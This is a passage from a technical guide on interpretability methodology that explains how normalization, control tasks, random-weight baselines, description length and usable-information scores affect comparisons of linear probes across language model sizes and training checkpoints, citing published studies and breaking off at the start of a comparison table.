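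The effect of normalization also differs between methods. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that it greatly improved probes on SimSiam and MaskFeat, whose features are on an unusual scale, and made no difference for DINO. Without normalization, a ranking of the three would partly reflect the scale of their features.

### Choosing a normalization for a comparison

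For the running example, a reasonable default is to standardize each coordinate instead of dividing them all by one RMS, and to keep tuning the penalty for each model and checkpoint. Cho and colleagues standardized their activations but used one penalty for all 11 models, whose widths ranged from 768 (GPT-2) to 5,120 (Qwen2.5 14B).

A second probe with different sensitivities, such as a mass-mean probe on activations whitened with a tuned constant, is a useful check. If both probes rank the checkpoints the same way, the shape of the activation distribution probably isn't producing the result. If they disagree, the next step is to check the participation ratio at each checkpoint. In the two-coordinate example, it falls from 1.8 to 1.0 between the checkpoints, which suggests that one direction now accounts for nearly all the variance.

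When applying a frozen probe to a new checkpoint, researchers can keep the old checkpoint's means and standard deviations or compute new ones. Recomputing them requires no labels and corrects for a shift or rescaling of the activations, but not a rotation. It can also hide real drift, so a paper should report which statistics the probe used.

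## Baselines for each model: control labels, untrained networks and the input alone

After the researcher has chosen a layer, a normalization and a penalty, the probe in the running example still scores 70% on the small model and 85% on the large one. Both scores beat the 50% expected from guessing, but that is a weak baseline because a probe can also beat it on a network with random weights, or on the input alone if the words in a sentence predict its label.

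Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, fitted logistic probes to the smallest GPT-2 and to a copy with randomly reset weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Task | Uniform guessing | Most frequent label | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.1 | 12.6 | 38.8 | 89.6 |
| Type of phrase | 3.3 | 35.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Type of named entity | 5.6 | 15.9 | 29.8 | 87.8 |
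| Semantic role | 1.5 | 33.4 | 48.0 | 77.4 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 50.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 81.2 |

In the last row, the probe on the trained network scores 31 points above guessing. But 78% of the examples have the same label, and the probe scores only 3 points above one on a network with random weights.

The scores from random guessing and from always predicting the most frequent label don't depend on the model, so subtracting either one from both scores in the running example leaves the 15-point gap unchanged. Only a baseline that depends on the model can change a comparison, and the researcher has to compute it separately for each size and checkpoint.

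He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted probes to the last hidden states of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B to tell whether the subject of an unfinished sentence was singular or plural. By the end of the models' training, probe accuracy was 1.00 for both on all three kinds of prompt in the paper's table, but it had started at different levels.

| Prompt | 1B at step 0 | 6.9B at step 0 | Gain, 1B | Gain, 6.9B |
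|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The judge by the street | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| The author that admires the senators | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The smaller model's larger gains on two of the three kinds of prompt don't mean it learned more, because both probes reached the maximum score of 1 and each gain is just the distance from the starting score to 1. The starting scores are also noisy, since each comes from a single random initialization and prompts built on only 20 or 30 subject nouns. In addition, Pythia-6.9B used a different initialization scheme from Pythia-1B.

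The 0.43 is below chance, and the stored results don't show why. One common cause is a dependence between training and test examples. An untrained network gives "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" similar activations. If the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a probe that has memorized the first as grammatical will wrongly label the second grammatical too. Keeping both sentences of a pair in the same set prevents this.

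### Control tasks

In one control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random part-of-speech tag, drawn in proportion to how often each tag occurs. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so the probe could learn the tags only by identifying each word and storing its tag. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

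| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was even less selective on a second task, predicting which word each word depends on. It scored higher on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

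The same subtraction can reverse a comparison between representations. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags using ELMo's first layer and 96.6% using the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

For the running example, the researcher could flip a coin for each verb form, so that every sentence containing "likes" gets the same label. Flipping a coin for each sentence wouldn't work as a control task, because test accuracy would be about 50% at any width and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points. Labels shuffled by sentence can show whether a score could be luck, but not whether the probe achieved it by memorizing words.

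### Objections to selectivity

Selectivity seems like a way to correct for width, since Cover's formula implies that a wider probe can memorize the labels of more words. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to it on several grounds in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A control task removes ambiguity, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. The best possible solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned weights, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because people also learn words by memorizing them.

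Pimentel and colleagues argue that a network's activations contain, in principle, as much information about a sentence's grammar as the text does, because different sentences almost never produce identical activations. On this view, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of that information, however complex the probe is. But the same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, so a training curve of this measure would be flat from step 0. Training changes how easily a simple probe with limited examples can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but they leave its definition to future work. Compression, which counts the bits needed to send the labels, is one attempt to measure it.

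Li, Cotterell and Sachan raise a different problem, which matters more for comparisons across training. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same on any network. They ran the part-of-speech control task on both copies of GPT-2.

| Logistic probe on | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with random weights | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| Trained GPT-2 | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
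| Difference | 50.7 | 13.0 | 37.7 |

Control accuracy was 13 points lower with random weights than with trained ones, and for a neural-network probe it fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The control accuracy that selectivity subtracts therefore changes with training. Here, subtracting it removes about a quarter of the improvement on the real tags, apparently because training also made words easier to identify. Some of the drop might come from the fitting, because the probes trained for one epoch with Adam and a difference in activation size between the two networks could have affected how close they came to converging.

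Hewitt and Liang partly answer this, since their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this dependence. They wanted to know whether one layer's advantage came from easier access to word identity, and control accuracy measures that access. It is a mistake to treat control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. Suppose that control accuracy in the running example is 55% on the small model and 72% on the large one (invented figures). Selectivity would be 15 points for the small model and 13 for the large one, so the small model would appear to represent grammaticality better. Reporting both accuracies for each model would show that the large model is better on both tasks and that word identity may account for part of its lead.

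Testing on held-out verbs settles the question more directly, because control accuracy then falls to chance on every model.

### Networks with random weights

An architecture-matched null is the same probe's score on a network with the same architecture but random weights. There are several ways to randomize the weights, and they control for different things.

Pythia already provides a step-0 checkpoint, which has the initialization that the model started from. However, it is only one random draw, and it gives one baseline score for the whole run, so subtracting it shifts the training curve down without changing its shape.

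Researchers can create as many untrained networks as their compute allows by drawing fresh random weights. The weights have to follow the model's own initialization scheme, because the software's default may produce activations of a different size.

The researcher can also shuffle the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps the values, including any unusually large ones, but destroys their arrangement. Because the values change during training, this baseline can differ between checkpoints. If it rises along with the trained network's probe results, part of that rise probably comes from the size and spread of the weights rather than from anything the network has learned to compute.

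*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found emotional responses in a dead fish. The test fits the probe to the trained network and to *B* randomized copies, then computes

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

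With 100 re-initializations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In the first experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of IMDb film reviews from BERT's activations, averaged over tokens. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks. In the second experiment, on part-of-speech tagging with BERT, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomized networks, and the effect sizes shrank substantially.

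These results don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A random network's outputs still retain much of the information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are good predictors of sentiment. The sentiment probes also had only about 900 training examples for 768 dimensions, so a trained network could represent sentiment in a more usable form and its probe might still not clearly outperform one trained on a random network.

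The third experiment used Pythia-160M and kept the trained embeddings, randomizing only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. At the embedding layer, they already explained about 45% of the variance, about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the random layers, they explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's last layers did better than probes on the randomized ones by about 25 standard deviations.

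Passing the embeddings through random layers made the coordinates harder to read, so a last-layer probe that explained 45% would have beaten the random network by seven points while adding nothing to what the embeddings held. It is safer to compare a score with the higher of the two baselines. The standard deviations are also a poor measure for comparing model sizes, because they depend on how much the randomized networks differ from one another, and that probably shrinks as networks get wider. The same improvement in accuracy would then be more standard deviations in a larger model, so it is better to report the difference in accuracy.

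The paper also lists randomly rotated activations as a possible null, but a converged probe with a penalty on squared weights would score the same on them as on the trained network's original activations.

### Baselines from the input alone

A probe on word counts doesn't use a network, and in the running example it mainly tests the dataset. Suppose half the subjects are singular and half plural, so "dogs like" and "dog likes" are grammatical and "dogs likes" and "dog like" are not. A weighted sum of word counts gives the two grammatical combinations the same total as the two ungrammatical ones, so logistic regression scores 50%. If every subject is plural, the same probe scores nearly 100% by detecting "likes". The researcher should run this check before extracting any activations.

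An untrained network can also encode word order. He et al. probed prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to" for whether the recipient is the first or second name. Each prompt had a counterpart with the roles swapped and exactly the same words, so word counts cannot predict the label. Yet a probe on Pythia-6.9B scored 0.92 at step 0, presumably because even random attention weights mix information about earlier tokens and their positions into the last one. With only a word-count baseline, the model would have seemed to learn nearly all of this during training.

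Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring the gain, which is the extra information about a label that activations provide over a fixed vector for each word. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a standard set of these vectors, in 11 languages. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages and negative in the other six, including Turkish, Tamil and Finnish. A true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates come from the difficulty of fitting the probe with limited data. In English, the uncertainty left about the tag was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, out of a total of 3.61. For grammatical dependency labels, the gain was positive in all 11 languages but was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

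Some labels can be predicted without knowing the words at all. He and colleagues ran into this when they probed the readout matrix of Pythia-160M, which has one row of weights per vocabulary token and turns the last activation into scores for the next token. They asked whether a probe could pick out the rows of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from all the others. Animal nouns might differ from other tokens in frequency or length, so at each of 32 checkpoints they ran three controls:

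- a probe on token metadata alone, namely frequency, length in characters, the length of the token's row, whether it starts with a space, and what kind of token it is;
- probes for sets of random tokens with the same metadata as the category;
- probes for labels shuffled among tokens with similar metadata.

The length of a token's row changes as the model trains, so even the metadata baseline had to be refitted at every checkpoint. This baseline predicted some categories well early in training. From step 512, the real probes' median accuracy was higher than the baseline's, and the probes for 33 of the 35 categories beat the 95th percentile of both random controls. By step 1,000, the probes for all 35 did.

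He and colleagues ran 20 permutations for each category and each random control. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore (1 + 0)/(20 + 1) = 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong a category's signal. Correcting for 35 categories by dividing 0.05 by 35 would require *p* to be at most about 0.0014, which takes at least 699 permutations. The result is still convincing as a whole. If no category had any signal, only one or two of the 35 would be expected to beat all 20 permutations by chance, and about three would exceed the 95th percentile, which with 20 values lies just above the second largest.

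They ran none of these controls on Pythia-1B, where the median category became decodable at step 512 instead of 256. Without these controls, it is hard to tell whether the difference in timing has anything to do with word meaning.

A leak between training and test tokens also distorted the comparison. "Dog" and "dog" are different tokens, and 37% of the category tokens in the test set had a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues put all variants of a word in the same split, median accuracy at steps 256 and 512 barely changed, but at the end of training it fell from 0.874 to 0.841 in Pythia-160M and by 0.060 in Pythia-1B. The leak exaggerated the rise in accuracy over training and inflated the larger model's final accuracy more than the smaller one's.

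### A baseline can be too easy to beat

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for benchmark contamination, meaning test questions that were in a model's training data. The probe is trained to separate benchmark questions from reference questions the model has not seen. Because the two sets may also differ in their text, Braun compared the probe with an input-only baseline made of averaged token embeddings, runs of three to five characters, surface features such as length and punctuation, and statistics from an unrelated language model.

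Subtracting such a baseline can produce false alarms if the baseline has many more features than the activations. Braun simulated activations with 96 dimensions and no contamination, varied the size of the baseline, and counted how often a test at the 5% level reported contamination.

| Features in the baseline | 96 | 400 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the baseline | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.570 |
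| False alarms, best layer minus baseline | 3% | 53% | 99% |

The large baseline had more features but the same number of examples, so it did worse on the same underlying signal and was easier to beat. In the running example, a baseline of 2,000 word counts would be at a disadvantage against the small model's 512 coordinates and might have an advantage over the large model's 5,120. This baseline would not change the gap between the models, but it could change which of them appears to do better than the input alone.

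The baseline also has to use the same number of examples as the main comparison. In one of Braun's two simulations, estimating it from half as many raised the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

### When a correction adds more noise than it removes

Braun avoided the problem of the baseline's size by testing the shape of the accuracy profile across layers. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that add up to zero, so any baseline that is the same at every layer cancels. But probes can detect differences in wording more easily at some layers than at others. When Braun simulated this, the false alarm rate reached 72%. To correct for this, Braun split the unseen reference questions into two halves that differed in some surface feature, probed for that difference at every layer, and subtracted the resulting profile. This reduced the false alarm rate to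 5%.

On real models the correction was very noisy. Braun recomputed it with different random splits in four audits of checkpoints whose developers had deliberately contaminated them. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used for the significance test, and that null treated the correction as a known number. Adding the correction's variance to the null raised one result's *p*-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. None of the audits found contamination, even in the deliberately contaminated models. The problem had not appeared in the simulations because there the surface feature used for splitting was closely tied to what really varied between items, while on real text it was a rough proxy.

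The change in *p* is about what you would expect from simple arithmetic. If the correction is independent of the null and has *r* times the null's standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + *r*²) times the null's. At *r* = 1.36, that factor is 1.69. A *p*-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations from the mean, and 2.43/1.69 is 1.44, which gives *p* = 0.075.

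The same thing happens in the running example. With 400 test sentences, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the two scores are independent. Suppose that untrained copies of the two models score 58% and 66%, and that these scores vary by 2 points from one initialization to the next (invented figures). The corrected gap is 7 points, and its standard error is

√(2.3² + 1.8² + 2.5² + 2.4² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 5.3.

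The first two terms are for the trained scores, the next two for the untrained scores, and the last two for the variation between initializations. The gap has fallen from five standard errors to 1.3. About half of the original gap may still have nothing to do with training, as the baseline suggests, but the data are no longer enough to show that the other half is real.

Averaging the baseline over 20 initializations nearly removes the last two terms. The others shrink only with more test sentences, or if the errors are correlated. Using the same test sentences for all four scores helps correlate the errors, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise only if its errors and the score's errors have a correlation greater than *r*/2, where *r* is again the ratio of their standard deviations. At Braun's ratios, the correlation would have to exceed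 0.65 to 0.78.

Estimating these errors requires refitting the probes, because resampling the test items with a fixed probe misses the variation in the fit. In Braun's simulations, a test based on such resampling gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0 to 2.5% for permutations that refitted the probe. Refitting is fast for ridge regression because its predictions are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels. With 1,000 items in each set and 2,048 dimensions, Braun computed the matrix in 6.5 seconds and ran 2,000 permutations in another 2.4 seconds, so there is little reason to stop at 20. Refitting a probe without this property 2,000 times would take an estimated 1.9 hours.

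## Scores other than accuracy

When a probe is already near 100% accuracy, its accuracy can hardly rise even if the classes keep moving apart. Suppose the two classes are round Gaussian clouds. Increasing their separation from 1 to 2 standard deviations raises the best possible accuracy from 69% to 84%, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises it only from 97.7% to 99.4%. With 400 test sentences, the second gain is only about two standard errors, so a study of checkpoints could easily miss it.

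One way to avoid the ceiling is to choose harder labels. On the morally loaded sentences where Reblitz-Richardson's probe leveled off near 95%, a classifier using only word counts reached 86%. On the pairs whose moral status depends on the whole sentence, the word-count classifier got 63%, and the probe leveled off near 77%. In a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of sentence construction and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to about 82% at step 9,000 and was 83% at step 36,000. A curve that flattens at 83% is better evidence that learning slowed than one that flattens at 95%, because accuracy could have risen further. It isn't proof, because a linear probe on averaged tokens may have a ceiling of its own.

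Harder labels also test a different property. To keep measuring the same property, the researcher can score the probe's probabilities as well as its decisions. If the probe gives the correct label probability *p*, its log loss on that sentence is −log₂ *p* bits. When the separation grows from 4 to 5, the best probe's average loss falls from about 0.09 bits to 0.025. But a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, since the loss is about 10 bits when the correct label gets probability 0.001.

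### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) turned log loss into a score for the whole learning process. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, the number of bits needed for each label would be its log loss. But Bob has no probe, and sending him the weights would also take bits.

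The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without compressing them, and both train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe to code the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. For *n* labels from *K* classes, with blocks ending at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S = *n*, the codelength is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁), summed over *i* = 1, …, *S* − 1,

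where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples gives to the correct labels of the next block. Compression is the uniform codelength, *n* log₂ *K*, divided by *L*.

The 1,600 training sentences of the running example have two equally common labels, so sending them uncompressed takes 1,600 bits. Suppose the probes have these losses (invented figures):

| Sentences sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Bits |
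|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | nothing | 1 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 sentences | 0.72 | 72 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 0.40 | 160 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 800 | 0.26 | 208 |

The total is 640 bits, so compression is 1,600/640 = 2.5. A probe that learned nothing would have a compression of 1, and a probe that often assigned high probability to wrong labels could score below 1.

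Compression has a ceiling too. The first block always takes 100 bits here, so even a perfect probe could not exceed a compression of 16. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data, which allows a compression of up to 1,000, so scores from different block schedules aren't comparable. Unequal classes also raise the score. If 78% of the labels are the same, coding the labels by class frequency, without using any activations, gives a compression of about 1.3.

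Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, does send the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a probability distribution, and the number of bits needed to send the weight grows with that distribution's distance from a prior agreed in advance, so a weight that can be imprecise takes fewer bits.

### Control labels and random encoders

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control task, in which each word has a randomly assigned tag. The probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The codelengths below come from the online code.

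| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. A large probe can memorize a random tag for every word, but only after many examples, and the online codelength includes the bits needed to send the labels before then. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings at layer 0, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Codelength also ranked layers 1 and 2 in the same order across five random seeds, while their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

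The second test compared the trained ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random matrices above them. The figures are for layer 1.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Codelength, trained | Codelength, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 kbits | 294 kbits |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 kbits | 1,081 kbits |
| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 kbits | 65 kbits |

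Voita and Titov argue that codelength shows the benefit of training much more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech, this is partly because the results are presented as accuracy instead of error rate. With random weights, the error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%, while the codelength grew by about half. The control task provides stronger evidence, because there accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order.

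The variational and online codes agreed on most comparisons but not on coreference at layer 2. There the variational code was longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 vs. 54.3 kbits), while the online code was shorter (55 vs. 65 kbits).

### Usable information

Codelength can improve during training even if, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, the information in the activations cannot increase. Their proof uses the data-processing inequality, which holds that no function of a variable can carry more information about a label than the variable itself. Activations are a function of the sentence. If no two sentences give the same activations, the sentence is also a function of the activations, so both carry the same amount of information about the label.

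Training can still make the label easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues knew of one work that might have formalized this, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Its motivating example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains all the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes the plans usable without adding Shannon information.

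The definition starts from a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach when predicting the label *Y* from the activations *X*, and *H*_V(*Y*) the lowest it can reach without looking at them. Usable information is

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*).

For balanced two-class labels, the first term is 1 bit. If the probe's loss in the running example levels off at 0.26 bits, the activations hold 0.74 bits of linearly usable information about grammaticality. If *V* contains every possible function, the measure becomes Shannon's mutual information, and the data-processing inequality applies again. The inequality doesn't apply to a restricted family, so a layer can have more usable information than the layer below it. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing then makes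 existing information more usable without creating any.

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses the measure to follow information from the prompt through the layers of language models. It plots only the negative of the second term, which is enough for comparing layers because the first term is the same at every layer.

The definition of usable information assumes unlimited data. If we estimated it on the 1,600 training sentences, the large model would have a full bit even for coin-flip labels, because its probe can fit any labels. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by a term that grows with the complexity of the probe family and typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. For linear regression with bounded weights, the bound also grows roughly with the square of the longest activation's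 length. If the activations have an RMS of 1, the bound is about ten times looser for the large model in the running example than for the small one. Measuring the loss on held-out sentences avoids overestimating usable information, but underestimates it when training examples are scarce.

### Scores that depend on the number of labels

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) relates these measures using a graph of the probe's loss against the number of labels. Validation loss is one point on the curve, description length is the area under the curve up to *n* labels, and mutual information corresponds to the curve's limit as the number of labels grows, for a sufficiently flexible probe. If two models' curves cross, which model looks better depends on *n*.

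Their example is a label computed as the parity of some of the bits in a string. One representation is the correct label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string. The noisy label is useful from the first example but never gives perfect predictions. The raw string is useless at first, but with enough examples an algorithm can solve for the rule exactly. They admit that the example is artificial, but they also found that rankings changed with *n* on real data.

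Compression depends on *n* even for a single model. If the researcher in the running example had 16,000 sentences and the loss stayed at 0.2 bits after the first 1,600, the codelength would be 640 + 14,400 × 0.2 = 3,520 bits, and compression would be 4.5 instead of 2.5. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides by the uniform codelength to compare languages with different amounts of data. This corrects for the number of labels, but not for the better probes that more labels produce.

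Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss instead of the number of labels. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss ε. Surplus description length adds up the loss above ε along the whole curve. In the worked example, reaching a target of 0.40 bits takes about 400 sentences. If the small model's probe does not reach that loss, the researcher can only report "more than 1,600" and needs more data before comparing the models at that target.

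### The accuracy-complexity frontier

Another approach is to report accuracy for probes of many complexities. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier for each representation, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, is a summary score. Pimentel and colleagues recommend showing the frontier curves too.

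They measured the complexity of a linear probe by the rank and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of its weight matrix. They measured how well a probe could memorize by its training accuracy on shuffled labels. They also considered description length but objected that changing the prior over the weights can change which probe counts as simple.

On part-of-speech labels in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and plain word identities beat BERT at every nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking up each word's most common tag already gives 86% accuracy in English. On full dependency parsing, which requires finding the word each word depends on, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

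For a two-class probe, only the nuclear norm can vary, and it equals the length of the weight vector. Larger activations need shorter weights, so the whole frontier shifts toward simpler probes as activations grow. Memorization is not measured in units that depend on activation size. The researcher can increase the penalty on the large model's probe until it memorizes shuffled labels no better than the small model's probe, then compare the two probes' accuracy on the real labels.

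### Which confounds remain

Changing the score doesn't change how the probe was fitted. Online compression is more sensitive to width than accuracy is, because its early blocks are scored with probes trained on very few examples. Voita and Titov had about 950,000 training tokens for ELMo's 1,024 dimensions, so even 0.1% of the tokens gave nearly one example per dimension. In the worked example, even the last probe, which has the most training data, is trained on only 800 sentences, or 1.6 per dimension in the small model and 0.16 in the large one. By Cover's formula, all the probes in this example could fit random labels perfectly in either model, so the penalty largely determines how confident they are on the next block.

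The round-cloud formula for mass-mean probes gives a rough size for the effect. If grammaticality has a true separation of 2 in both models and the probes' probabilities are well calibrated, compression with the five blocks above would be about 1.36 at width 512 and 1.07 at width 5,120. The same formula gave accuracies of 81% and 69% for probes fitted on all 1,600 sentences. The wide model's lead over guessing in accuracy is about three-fifths of the small model's, but its gain in compression is only a fifth as large. Real activations are less spread out, so the actual drop should be smaller.

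| Score | Hidden width | Activation size | Activation shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | affected | affected through the penalty or training steps | affected in the same way |
| Online compression | affected, most in the early blocks | affected in every block | affected in every block |
| Linearly usable information, unlimited data and weights | a wider model has a larger probe family | no effect | no effect from an invertible linear change |
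| The same, estimated from few labels | affected | affected if the probe has a penalty | affected |
| Examples needed for a fixed loss | affected, and reported as a cost in labels | affected unless tuned | affected |
| Frontier by weight norm | affected | shifts the frontier | affected |
| Frontier by memorization | partly matched by equal memorization | little effect if the range of penalties is wide | affected |

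The variational code also depends on the scale of the activations. If they grow and the probe's weights shrink to match, the number of bits needed to encode the weights changes, unless the prior is scale-free. The online code needs no prior, and the researcher can retune the probe's regularization penalty before each block, using only the sentences already transmitted.

Reporting the loss on every block shows whether a gap comes from the start of the learning curve or remains at its end. The researcher should also compute the codelength of control labels separately for each model. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, holds that a selective probe's codelength on the control task should be no shorter than the uniform codelength.

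### Description length across checkpoints and sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes the most extensive use of codelength on checkpoints. It trained nine new runs of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and probed seven linguistic tasks with variational codes. It reports macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) and a codelength ratio, which divides each model's codelength by its codelength at step 0, so every size has its own untrained baseline.

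F1 and codelength both began to improve around step 1,000 and leveled off near step 10,000 for most tasks. Codelength showed no long period of later learning that F1 had missed, which suggests that the plateau was not only a ceiling effect. F1 rose with model size on both syntactic and semantic tasks, but the final codelength ratio for syntax was similar at all sizes, so some of the larger models' advantage on syntax may have been present before training. On semantic tasks, models above 100 million weights had ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower (better).

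The codelength ratio's trajectories correlated at 0.98 across model sizes, which van der Wal and colleagues take as a sign that small models predict large ones. Any curves that start near chance and flatten around step 10,000 would correlate strongly, so the correlation is weak evidence that models of different sizes learn in the same way. Dividing by the step-0 codelength also doesn't correct for changes in the size and shape of activations after step 0.

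### Holmes

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) built *Holmes*, a benchmark that records compression and selectivity beside the usual task score. Its 208 English datasets cover word structure, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse. They fitted linear probes to the last layer of 59 language models, five times for each dataset. Average compression was 1.9 and average selectivity 0.31, though to save compute they measured selectivity only for models with 10 to 200 million weights.

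They justify ranking models by task score because it correlated with compression (rank correlation 0.64) and selectivity (0.65). But each data point is one dataset, with scores averaged over models. Datasets with high task scores therefore tend to have high compression and selectivity too, but the correlations don't show whether the three scores would rank models in the same order.

The scores rose with model size in Pythia and T5, most clearly above 0.5 billion weights in Pythia and 1 billion in T5. Morphology and syntax scores jumped at those sizes and then improved slowly, while scores in the other categories rose more steadily. The first Pythia model above 0.5 billion weights, Pythia-1B, has twice the hidden width of Pythia-410M, so the jump coincides with a doubling of the probe's weights. Holmes has no selectivity scores in this size range. It also probes only the last layer, which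 adds the depth confound. The trend may well be real, but the benchmark doesn't separate it from these changes.

Waldis and colleagues also made FlashHolmes, a version that keeps 1/32 of the training examples and needs about 3% of the compute. A model's rank on FlashHolmes is usually within about 1.5 places of its rank on the full benchmark. That check covers the ranking as a whole, but the smaller training set should hurt probes on the widest models most, because they have the fewest examples per dimension.

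In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) ran FlashHolmes on models with 1 to 14 billion weights and on lower-precision copies, and compared the results with how well each model's activations predicted brain scans of people listening to stories. The models with about 1 billion weights kept their probe scores but predicted the scans clearly worse than models with 3 billion. Oota and colleagues conclude that linguistic competence and similarity to the brain don't always go together. Their main comparison uses aggregated task scores without compression or selectivity. The small models may represent the linguistic properties as well as the larger ones do, or FlashHolmes's reduced training sets may have lowered the probe scores of the wider models.

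## Three published comparisons checked

Three studies from 2026 compare probe results across model sizes, checkpoints, or both. Li and Kim tested how often a probe can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 finished models. Carmichael probed the Pythia models for errors that a model's own confidence does not reveal, a property Carmichael calls observability. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed for name-and-task pairs given in the prompt (in-context binding) and followed the results through pretraining and post-training. The table lists how each study handled the steps where a comparison can go wrong.

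| Check | Grammaticality (Li and Kim) | Observability (Carmichael) | Binding (Ravulapalli and Chadha) |
|---|---|---|---|
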